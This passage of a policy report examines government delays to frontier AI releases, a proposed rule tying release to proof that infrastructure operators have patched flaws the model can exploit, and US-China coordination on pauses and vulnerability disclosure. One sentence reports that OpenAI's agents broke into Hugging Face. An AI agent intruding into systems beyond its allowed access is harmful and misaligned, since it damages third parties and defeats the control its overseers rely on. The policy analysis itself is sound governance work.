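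| Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber | Received the model before release | No reported delay |

The request to OpenAI was the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The White House offices of the national cyber director and the science adviser made the request. CAISI then tested the model, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions.

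The preview lasted 13 days. OpenAI said it was starting with a small group at the government's request, but *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) also gives the model's stronger cyber abilities as a reason for a phased release, so the government may not have been responsible for all 13 days. OpenAI said that government-requested limits shouldn't become "the long-term default," and argued that they keep the best tools from cyber defenders, among others. About a month after the public launch, Calif's researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to find the PHP2Shell exploit. This gives some support to OpenAI's argument, although a security firm like Calif might have gained access even under such limits.

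When Axios reported that OpenAI had a "green light" to launch, a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that timing was entirely up to the companies. This accurately describes the order, but it is less convincing as a description of the situation in June 2026, when the government had just forced the best models of OpenAI's main competitor offline.

The government may have influenced other launches since August. Both the framework and the reviews are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a launch was delayed because of a review or because the model wasn't ready.

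### How can the government press a developer without a licensing law?

The June action against Anthropic was an "is-informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs a license for a particular export. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department relied on its powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence.

Both uses were new. The department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. In three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, it had concluded that using software remotely, without receiving the code, was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought the department lacked that power. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The government withdrew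 the controls before the end of the month, so the courts may never decide whether it could impose them again.

Anthropic had to make commitments to the US government to get the restrictions on its models lifted. According to DW, it agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments.

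Anthropic might well have agreed to most of this anyway, since it had supported voluntary vetting in May. It also wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear and fair law. But its promise to cooperate on future models wasn't entirely voluntary, because Anthropic made it while the government was keeping two of the company's products offline.

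The Pentagon had put a different kind of pressure on Anthropic earlier in the year. It wanted to use the company's models for "any lawful purpose," while Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. When Anthropic refused to drop those limits, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, which can cut a company off from defense work.

The courts have disagreed about this. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

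This dispute was about how the military could use a model, not when the public could buy it, so it doesn't prove that the government would punish an early release. But it shows how much damage the government can do to a developer without a licensing law. A developer asked to wait has to consider the risk to its government contracts, export permissions and foreign staff. In the earlier payoff formula, that pressure lowers the profit from releasing early.

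The Pentagon penalized Anthropic for restricting its models too much, and about three months later the Commerce Department penalized it for restricting them too little. The appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Developers need that kind of control to delay a release, update a model's filters or withdraw a model, but those that want military customers now have a reason to give some of it up.

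Unpredictable government intervention may make a release harder to plan than strict rules would. A developer can start a fixed 30-day review 30 days earlier, but it can't plan around a letter like the one Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, three days after launch.

### What did the November 2026 elections change?

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins and take control in January 2027, which makes it more likely that Congress will examine how the Trump administration has used the June order. The elections didn't change the order itself, and Trump can still amend or revoke it without Congress.

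The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Committees could demand the text of the framework and ask developers whether officials pressed them to change a launch date. The administration might refuse to hand over classified material, but classification would be a weak excuse for withholding the rules on who gets early access.

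New laws will be harder to pass. Transformer (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses. Transformer also found that AI didn't seem to have decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so most new members lack a clear mandate on release timing. However, the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly while groups favoring safety rules did well, which may make members less afraid of opposing the industry.

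The FRONTIER Act, a bill co-sponsored by the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan, already has support from both parties. It would put oversight of frontier AI under civilian leadership, whereas the June order leaves the main decision to the head of the NSA, a military agency.

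## Could a regulator tie release to proof that defenders are ready?

A law that lets an official delay a release must also specify what ends the delay. One option is a safety certificate, stating that the model is safe to release because its filters work and its developer can control it. The other is a readiness certificate, stating that critical systems such as hospitals and power stations could withstand attacks by people who use the model.

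A developer could earn a safety certificate for a model with excellent filters while thousands of water systems still ran vulnerable software. A readiness certificate would show that defenders were prepared for attacks using any model of similar skill, including a stolen or foreign one. But a developer couldn't earn it alone, because it would depend on work by thousands of other organizations.

None of the main US proposals published by early December 2026 requires a certificate that defenders are ready. Nearly all of them call for assessing the model and its developer.

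### What would the proposals certify?

In June 2026, Amodei argued in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments should regulate frontier models the way they regulate airplanes. Outside testers would check the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier, but the evaluator in that proposal couldn't block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

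Under Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), an agency could intervene if a developer hadn't published the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. Unpatched software at power stations would affect that decision only if the evaluator counted it as part of the risk.

The second half of the framework is about hardening. Anthropic wants governments to handle 10 to 100 times as many vulnerability reports, each in under seven days, and to set binding patching schedules for infrastructure operators. It also wants them to pay for engineers to help small water utilities, school districts and regional hospitals. But the framework doesn't tie release to any of this, so a developer could release a model that had passed its tests even if no utility had patched anything. Anthropic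 expects some of the hardening to take years, which may be why it didn't make hardening a condition of release.

In November, Amodei proposed that the power to block models also cover their training and internal use, in a passage that Lifland quotes. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to limiting the computing power used for AI research, but prefers blocking models whose safeguards haven't kept up, because that rewards developers for building safer technology. These safeguards are the developer's own, not those of a hospital or a bank. A federal center for superintelligence standards could decide when a pause was necessary.

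Anthropic had also drafted a bill, which Politico obtained in October. It would let the government block only models that might cause at least $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The Commerce Department would first have to convince a federal judge. Amodei has since admitted that the draft's clause overriding state laws was too broad, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026).

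The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) leaves more room to consider whether defenders are ready. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk," with a similar threshold of deaths and damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days and could be renewed if the Secretary made a new finding. The Secretary would have to lift the order once the risk was no longer imminent, and a developer could argue that it no longer was because hospitals and utilities had patched the relevant flaws. Readiness could therefore end a delay, but the bill doesn't define readiness or require anyone to patch.

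The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes two changes to the voluntary review that Trump's June order created. The NSA's director sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. The Federation wants federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to make independent assessments, because developers don't fund those centers. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access. Those criteria would cover which defenders can start work, but not whether they have finished it.

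Commey comes closest to proposing a readiness test, though as advice for release reviews rather than as a draft law. Commey would judge a defender-first window by the tested patches and protected assets it produces. Before opening a window, reviewers would estimate how quickly the chosen defenders could deploy protection and how much of the defending population those defenders covered.

### State laws and the proposed ban

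California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that California's law has been in force since January 2026 and the other two take effect at the start of 2027. New York will require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

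An audit can reveal that a developer ignored its own safety framework, but it doesn't check whether a water utility has installed a patch. California could still influence what other governments require, since Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how the state applies the law to matter worldwide.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). TechSpot reports that developers who violated it could face 20 years in prison. Because the bill bans systems by type, patching would not make a banned model legal.

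### Airplanes, drugs and nuclear plants

Amodei's comparison with airplanes fits a safety certificate for the model better than a test of whether defenders are ready. The Federal Aviation Administration checks that an airplane is safe to fly, but doesn't check whether the houses under its route could survive a crash. Drug regulators likewise judge the drug without waiting until every hospital is ready to treat its side effects. A process like drug approval would also be far too slow for AI. Amodei says a drug typically takes 7 to 8 years to get through it, and Anthropic would release more than 40 models in that time at its early 2026 pace.

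A hacking model can do harm while working exactly as its user intends, whereas airplanes and drugs mostly do harm when something goes wrong with them. The damage from a hacking model depends heavily on whether the victim has patched. That gives a regulator a reason to consider how ready potential victims are, even though aviation and drug regulators don't.

Nuclear power is a better precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US regulators began to require workable emergency plans for the area around a reactor before it could run at full power. Suffolk County, on Long Island, decided that nobody could evacuate the area safely and refused to help plan for emergencies at the new Shoreham plant. The finished plant never operated commercially. In 1987 the regulator changed its rules so that a local government's refusal wouldn't automatically block a license.

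### What might a readiness rule look like?

The rule below is an illustration, not anyone's proposal. Under it, the developer would delay general release while selected defenders used the model to find flaws and help fix them.

| Part of the rule | Illustrative choice |
|---|---|
| Flaws | Those that testers can exploit with the model. The list closes on the first day. |
| Systems | Affected systems in water, power and hospitals, plus internet-facing servers. Each of the four groups gets its own score. |
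| Share protected | 80%, counting systems that the owner has isolated instead of patching |
| Testing | An independent assessor checks 200 random systems in each group, and at least 170 must pass. |
| Signatures | A senior manager at each operator, then the assessor, then the head of CISA |
| Maximum wait | 120 days |
| Emergency exception | The wait ends early if a comparable model becomes available to the public. |

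The rule requires 170 passes rather than 160 (exactly 80%) because a random sample can contain a higher share of protected systems than the whole group does. A group with 80% of its systems protected would have about a 4% chance of passing, while a group with 90% protected would have about a 99% chance.

The maximum wait is just under four months, the shortest gap that AISI found between closed and open-weight models on cyber tasks. The next table uses the earlier patching model to estimate how many systems would be patched by then. The last column assumes that maintainers first need 70 days to write the patch, as they did for PHP2Shell.

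| Average time to install a patch | Patched by day 120 if the patch exists on day 1 | Patched by day 120 if the patch takes 70 days |
|---|---|---|
| 63 days | 85% | 55% |
| 126 days | 61% | 33% |
| One year | 28% | 13% |

Only the group that patches fastest gets past 80%, and only if a patch is available immediately. In every other case, operators would have to isolate many of their systems or the developer would have to wait the full 120 days. For equipment that takes a year on average to patch, operators would have to isolate another 52% of the machines even if a patch were available on the first day.

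In practice, then, the rule would often work like a fixed 120-day wait. It would still have some value because the public would learn which groups were unprotected and developers would have a reason to help them.

### How would it handle difficult cases?

If the rule required every system to be ready, one slow, small utility could block every release, much as Suffolk County helped to block the Shoreham nuclear plant. The utility wouldn't pay for the delay and might demand money to cooperate. Requiring only 80% of systems to be ready would prevent this, but a large group of slow utilities could still delay a release.

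Suppose that 750 of 1,000 water utilities are protected, so 50 more are needed to reach 80%. If a new model would add $5 billion a year to a developer's revenue, each week of delay costs about $100 million in sales. The developer could therefore spend up to $2 million on each of those 50 utilities to release the model a week earlier. This would benefit the utilities, although some might put off patching in the hope of getting paid.

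It would be better to make the utility responsible for its own delay. Under Anthropic's proposal for binding patching schedules, the government could fine a utility that missed its deadline without delaying the model for everyone else. The schedule would have to allow for planned shutdowns, and a fine makes little sense if the utility can't afford to do the work.

An operator might falsely claim to have patched its systems to avoid embarrassment or expense. If a whole group claimed 90% protection but had only 70%, the random sample would almost certainly reveal it. But if each of 1,000 operators has one system and an assessor checks 200 of them, any particular operator has only a 20% chance of being checked. If an operator saved $200,000 by lying, the fine would have to exceed $1 million for the lie to lose money on average.

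The assessor might also be dishonest, or too friendly to the developer. In its framework, Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, so that developers can't pick a lenient one. The FRONTIER Act would make the lead assessor sign each report and certify that it was accurate and free of conflicts of interest. The same safeguards could work for hospital inspections, where the person signing should have tested the systems rather than read the operator's paperwork.

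Suppose a Chinese developer publishes a comparable open-weight model on day 60. Attackers could then download it, so holding back the American model for another 60 days would mostly keep it from defenders who aren't on the access list. Under the emergency exception, the American developer could release its model with filters. Operators would still have to finish patching, and more urgently.

The hard part is deciding what counts as comparable, because the developer has an interest in saying that any new rival qualifies. A government tester could require the rival to build at least 80% as many exploits as the held model. GLM-5.3 would have counted as comparable to Mythos Preview under that rule, while Kimi K3 probably would not have.

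The exception wouldn't have mattered in 2026, because a 120-day wait that began with the announcement of Mythos Preview would have ended on August 5, about three weeks before GLM-5.3's weights were due.

### Objections to a readiness rule

Large companies might shape the rule to suit themselves. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture," in which an industry gains control over its own regulation. A rich company can survive a 120-day wait more easily than a startup. Anthropic's framework would exempt developers that earn $500 million or less a year from AI and spend no more than $1 billion on research. This would protect most startups, but it could also exempt a dangerous model that was cheap to build.

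Later developers would also benefit from the first one's wait, because a rival that finished a similar model six months later would find many of the flaws already patched. This limits the advantage of established companies, but whoever reaches a capability first would bear most of the delay. Infrastructure operators could also shape the rule in their own interest by lobbying to leave their oldest equipment off the list.

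The government may not have enough staff to enforce such a rule. Each model would require 800 inspections, 200 in each of four groups. At the earlier pace of six models in three months, that would be 19,200 a year. Applying the rule only to models that are much better at hacking than their predecessors would greatly reduce this number, and assessors could check internet-facing servers remotely. But inspecting hospitals and power stations would still be slow, and CISA is already short of staff.

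The Institute for Security and Technology found that most of what OpenAI's simpler proposal needs doesn't exist yet, and that policymakers are responsible for building much of it. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the cost of adding its research centers would be manageable because they already have government contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. That is plausible for testing a few models a year but less plausible for visiting thousands of water utilities, so a trial in one sector would be a sensible start.

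A mandatory rule would also need a new law. The FRONTIER Act could be the basis, but it would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Congress would have to add defender readiness to that procedure or create a separate one. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that a competing House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models.

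Neither is close to passing. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress begins in January have to start again. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. A readiness rule would be far more demanding than anything the states have passed.

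Requiring proof that defenders are ready would have one legal advantage over requiring a safety certificate, because it is much easier to establish whether a hospital has installed a particular patch than how risky a model is. Lifland supports giving the government power to block models, but expects its judgments to be disputed because the science of measuring models' risks is so immature. Under a readiness rule, officials would still have to choose which flaws must be patched and what share of defenders must have patched them, and a developer could challenge both choices in court.

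Finally, an American rule can't stop a foreign developer from publishing a model. Mowshowitz summarizes Amodei as replying that the US has other ways to slow China down and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. That reply is stronger for a 120-day wait than for an open-ended one, but the lead varies. If the lead in hacking skill shrank to about 60 days, the exception would end most waits about halfway through, and only operators that patched in the first two months would be ready.

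## Could rival states agree on timing or fix vulnerabilities together?

An American waiting period doesn't bind Chinese developers, but the two governments could agree to wait together. Even if they can't agree on when to release a model, they might still cooperate to fix the flaws it finds, because hospitals and banks in both countries run much of the same software and can use the same patches.

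### What did AI employees ask for?

The best-known request for shared timing is *Pacing the Frontier*, in which employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to slow down automated AI research. On its release day, July 28, 2026, it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. It argues that society may need a way to "buy time," partly to develop security measures.

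Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories did not yet ask any company to slow down. Experts told Nolan that the companies want a neutral, government-backed party to check that all of them are slowing down at the same time.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Sam Altman said on a podcast that developers may have to slow down to allow "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels." Axios also reported that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording and that Altman had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

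Support for the statement varied by company. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduced a count, based on LinkedIn's staff numbers, in which about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's, including DeepMind. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but xAI was conspicuously missing.

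Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence could kill everyone, thought the statement played down the danger. He also doubted that "security measures" would restrain a machine that could improve itself. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was soft, but thought the ambiguity was deliberate and had won more signatures. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected the call to slow down and argued that a few institutions shouldn't control superintelligence, according to Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic back calls for US to pace tech development*.

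One signatory, Geoff Penington of OpenAI, pointed out that competitors that agree among themselves when to launch products may break antitrust law, which is another reason to involve a government.

Although the statement isn't about hardening, the same tools for checking what developers do could also help to enforce a shared hold.

### What would a timing agreement have to check?

An agreement could limit general release, training or internal use, and these are not equally visible from outside.

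| What the agreement limits | What a rival can see | What a rival can't easily see |
|---|---|---|
| General release | A public launch or published weights, usually within hours | Private access for an army or a few chosen companies |
| Training | Large data centers and roughly how much power they use | Whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers |
| Internal use | Almost nothing | Who is using a finished model, and for what |

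Seeing more requires inspectors, and the AI Futures Project has suggested how they might work inside the US. The simplest rule would require companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, so that any training would be a violation. Auditors with the same access as a privileged employee would check the company's claims against what its computers were doing. Even then, a company could prepare training data in advance or pay somebody else to generate it.

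Auditing a limit on internal use would take more judgment. Under one of the group's proposals, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Auditors would have to read records of what a newer model was doing and decide whether it counted as research.

Few governments would give a rival's inspectors that much access. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) examined Anthropic's call in June for a coordinated pause. Anthropic had cited a Cold War missile treaty as evidence that rivals can verify such a deal, but conceded that AI would be harder to check than nuclear weapons. The paper argued that companies can train models secretly in private data centers, and that no independent body exists to verify a pause. It also pointed out that the Pentagon had just arranged to run eight companies'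 AI on classified networks, which foreign inspectors couldn't access.

A shared hold on general release avoids most of this. If a Chinese developer published its weights on day 30 of a 120-day hold, American officials would know almost immediately and could let their own developers release too. But nobody could recall the published weights, and both governments could still use the strongest models privately.

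### How would Plan A work?

The AI Futures Project has also published a much more ambitious scheme called Plan A, which Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes as basically an arms control deal between the US and China. In the group's *AI 2040*, which it calls a recommendation and not a prediction, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Each country would regulate its own companies but could check what the other was doing. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) describes a target of tracking 98.5% of AI chips at audited sites. Rodriguez and Cox put the initial cost of the equipment in the single-digit billions of dollars, plus perhaps 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data center, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion data center.

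The plan also has to discourage a country from building up its computing power under the deal and then leaving. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each side could hold a kill switch for the other's new computers, or the US could build its data centers in Mongolia and China could build its in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without starting a world war.

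Suppose that a country has 10 million AI chips and normally uses a million of them for three months to train a frontier model. If it hid the remaining 1.5% of its chips, or 150,000, the same training would take roughly 20 months on them. But those chips could run more than 2,300 copies of Kimi K3, at the 64 chips per copy that Moonshot recommends. Plan A might therefore prevent a secret race to build the next model but do little to stop a state from hacking with an existing one.

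Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that politics is a bigger obstacle to a deal than verification. In his view, China would want access to algorithms and time to catch up, which the United States would probably refuse, and China would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. This objection is serious for a ten-year slowdown but weaker for a short shared hold, because neither country would gain ground on the other if both held every new model for 60 days.

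Plan A also can't be ready in time to help with the current backlog of flaws. The verification technology would take one to two years to develop, while open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by a few months.

### What did the US and China agree on in 2026?

The actual talks have been much more modest. Before the Beijing summit in May, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, argued that AI belonged on the agenda because criminals could misuse a model from either country to do harm anywhere. At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted it to cover ways of keeping powerful models away from "nonstate actors," Semafor reported. Both governments could share that aim, since a ransomware gang can attack either of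 them.

In September, the leaders agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the two governments even used different names for the dialogue, which the White House called the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council called the "AI Dialogue."

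In November, Bessent expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could help the two countries delay releases together later, because they would have to agree on which models were dangerous enough to delay. But the dialogue included no commitment to slow development, as ChinaTechNews pointed out in *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

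Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on November 19 that AI should have "minimum guardrails." According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump said they hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant. He said the same day that he wouldn't allow strong regulation. The US had tightened its restrictions on chip sales three days before the meeting. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action, but he wanted American developers to keep their lead as a defense against Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

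So by early December the governments had a way to talk about AI, but no agreement on when to release it.

### Should a government tell its rival about a flaw?

Joint repair has its own difficulty, because a report that helps a rival to protect its systems also tells it how to attack yours.

Suppose that an American agency uses a frontier model to find a flaw in software that both countries run. The timings are the same as in the earlier patching example: 90 days to write a patch, 30 more to install it, and one day to build an exploit. The amounts of money here are invented:

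- If the US keeps the flaw secret, it gains intelligence worth $1 billion by using the flaw to spy. But criminals may find the flaw too, at an expected cost of $3 billion.
- If the maker patches the flaw, the expected cost of criminal attacks falls to $0.5 billion. If somebody publishes the flaw before a patch exists, that cost is $2.5 billion.
- Every day on which China has an exploit and American machines lack the patch costs the US $30 million, if China chooses to attack.

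| What the US does | What China does | Days exposed to China | US payoff ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the flaw secret | Doesn't know about it | 0 | −2.0 |
| Tells China and the maker at once | Only protects itself | 0 | −0.5 |
| Tells China and the maker at once | Attacks | 119 | −4.1 |
| Publishes the flaw at once | Attacks | 119 | −6.1 |
| Tells only the maker | Attacks after the patch comes out | 29 | −1.4 |

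Telling China directly about a software flaw is better than keeping it secret only if the US is more than 58% confident that China won't attack. Telling only the software's maker is better than secrecy even if China attacks on every day it can. Chinese and American hospitals still get the patch on the same day, so the two countries fix the flaw together without having to trust each other.

**Simultaneous publication** treats both governments equally, but its effect depends on the date. Publishing on the first day is the worst choice in the table because everyone can exploit the vulnerability before a patch exists. Publishing once the patch is ready gives the same result as telling only the maker.

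**A neutral intermediary** could take reports from both governments, pass them to the maker and notify everyone when the patch comes out. The US would again get −1.4, so the intermediary adds nothing if the maker is already trustworthy, though it could still help an agency conceal that it found the flaw. If a leak revealed the flaw to China on the first day, the US would lose another $2.7 billion, so using the intermediary is better than secrecy only if the chance of such a leak is below about 23%.

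Secrecy becomes attractive again when a flaw is very useful for spying. In this example, the agency would keep a flaw secret if it provided more than about $1.6 billion worth of intelligence.

Secrecy becomes less attractive if China is likely to find the same flaw by itself. RAND estimated in 2017 that, after a year, outsiders had discovered and disclosed only about 5.7% of a typical stockpile of zero-days. If China had a 5.7% chance of finding and using the flaw, secrecy would be worth −2.2 in the example, and at 50% it would be worth −3.8. Two countries that scan the same code with similar models will probably find many of the same flaws, although nobody has measured how many.

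### How do real disclosure rules compare?

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. Under a charter the White House published in 2017, officials from about ten departments and agencies weigh the flaw's value for spying against the harm it could do at home. The NSA runs the secretariat. The government disclosed 39 flaws this way in the 2023 fiscal year, so agencies that found thousands with a frontier model could easily overwhelm the process.

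The process covers only flaws that the government finds or acquires. A private company can report a flaw directly to the vendor, as Anthropic does, which is why most flaws in the public record never reach the officials involved.

The WannaCry attack of 2017 shows that a secret flaw can also leak. The NSA had reportedly used the flaw for more than five years and told Microsoft about it only after someone stole the agency's tools. Hackers whom the US later linked to North Korea then used the flaw to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals and Chinese universities.

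China's rule, in force since September 2021, undermines the option of telling only the maker, because suppliers of software and network equipment in China must report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, found in 2023 that these reports can reach China's main civilian intelligence agency. In the example, a report to a company covered by the rule would leave American machines exposed for up to 117 days, with a payoff of −4.0, almost as bad as telling a hostile government directly.

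The same rule bars people in China from giving undisclosed flaws to foreign organizations other than the product's supplier. A Chinese researcher could therefore report a bug in Windows to Microsoft but not to a neutral intermediary in Geneva. The government also expects to hear about such reports promptly. In 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business reported one of the worst flaws in years to the maintainers of Log4j, a widely used logging tool. The ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because it hadn't told the government about the flaw quickly enough.

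Microsoft runs a program that gives security companies details of flaws before patches come out, so that they can prepare protection for their customers. In July 2025, hackers attacked its SharePoint software around the time a patch for it came out, and Microsoft blamed Chinese groups for many of the attacks. It investigated whether the program had leaked, but hasn't publicly shown that it did. In August it stopped giving example exploit code to participants in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China. They now get a general description of each flaw when its patch comes out.

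In the example, this moves those companies from the third row of the table to the last. Microsoft no longer has to guess which partner might pass details to a government. But the Chinese companies' customers, who may be ordinary businesses, get protection later.

International promises have achieved less. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the US and China, agreed that states should encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and share information on remedies. The norm is voluntary. It doesn't set a deadline, specify who should get the report or forbid governments from keeping flaws secret, so the US and China can both claim to follow it.

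The US and China also agreed that year not to hack for trade secrets to help their companies. The security firm FireEye saw a sharp fall in intrusions by Chinese groups, but the decline had begun about a year before the agreement. In 2018 a senior NSA official said China was violating the deal. The agreement didn't cover ordinary spying or flaws in shared software, so it is only indirect evidence about whether rivals could fix vulnerabilities together. But it suggests that a government should be careful about disclosing a flaw to a rival in return for a promise not to use it, because victims may not discover a broken promise until months later.

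### Which arrangements need trust?

A useful test is what a cheat could do and how soon the other side would notice.

| Arrangement | Needs trust in the rival? | How soon would cheating show? |
|---|---|---|
| Report flaws only to a maker that won't pass them on | No | There is no promise to break |
| Publish details once a patch is ready | No | There is no promise to break |
| Use a neutral intermediary | No, but both sides must trust the intermediary | Perhaps only after an attack |
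| Hold general release together | Some | Within hours, but published weights can't come back |
| Pause training together | A lot without inspectors, less with them | Perhaps months |
| Limit internal use together | A lot, even with inspectors | Perhaps never |
| Warn the rival before a patch exists | A lot | Perhaps never |

The last row has an exception when criminals are already using a flaw. The rival can then learn much of the same information from the attacks, so a warning gives away much less, and a quick alert could protect hospitals in both countries. The new US–China incident channel would suit these alerts, but the governments haven't decided who will answer it.

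Either government could report more flaws to software makers without the other's agreement, and China could exempt reports about foreign software from its two-day rule if it wanted more of them. But more reports won't help much while volunteers already have thousands to work through. Both governments could pay those volunteers or lend them engineers to write and test patches. This would help protect each country's own hospitals without requiring either government to tell the other about unpatched flaws.
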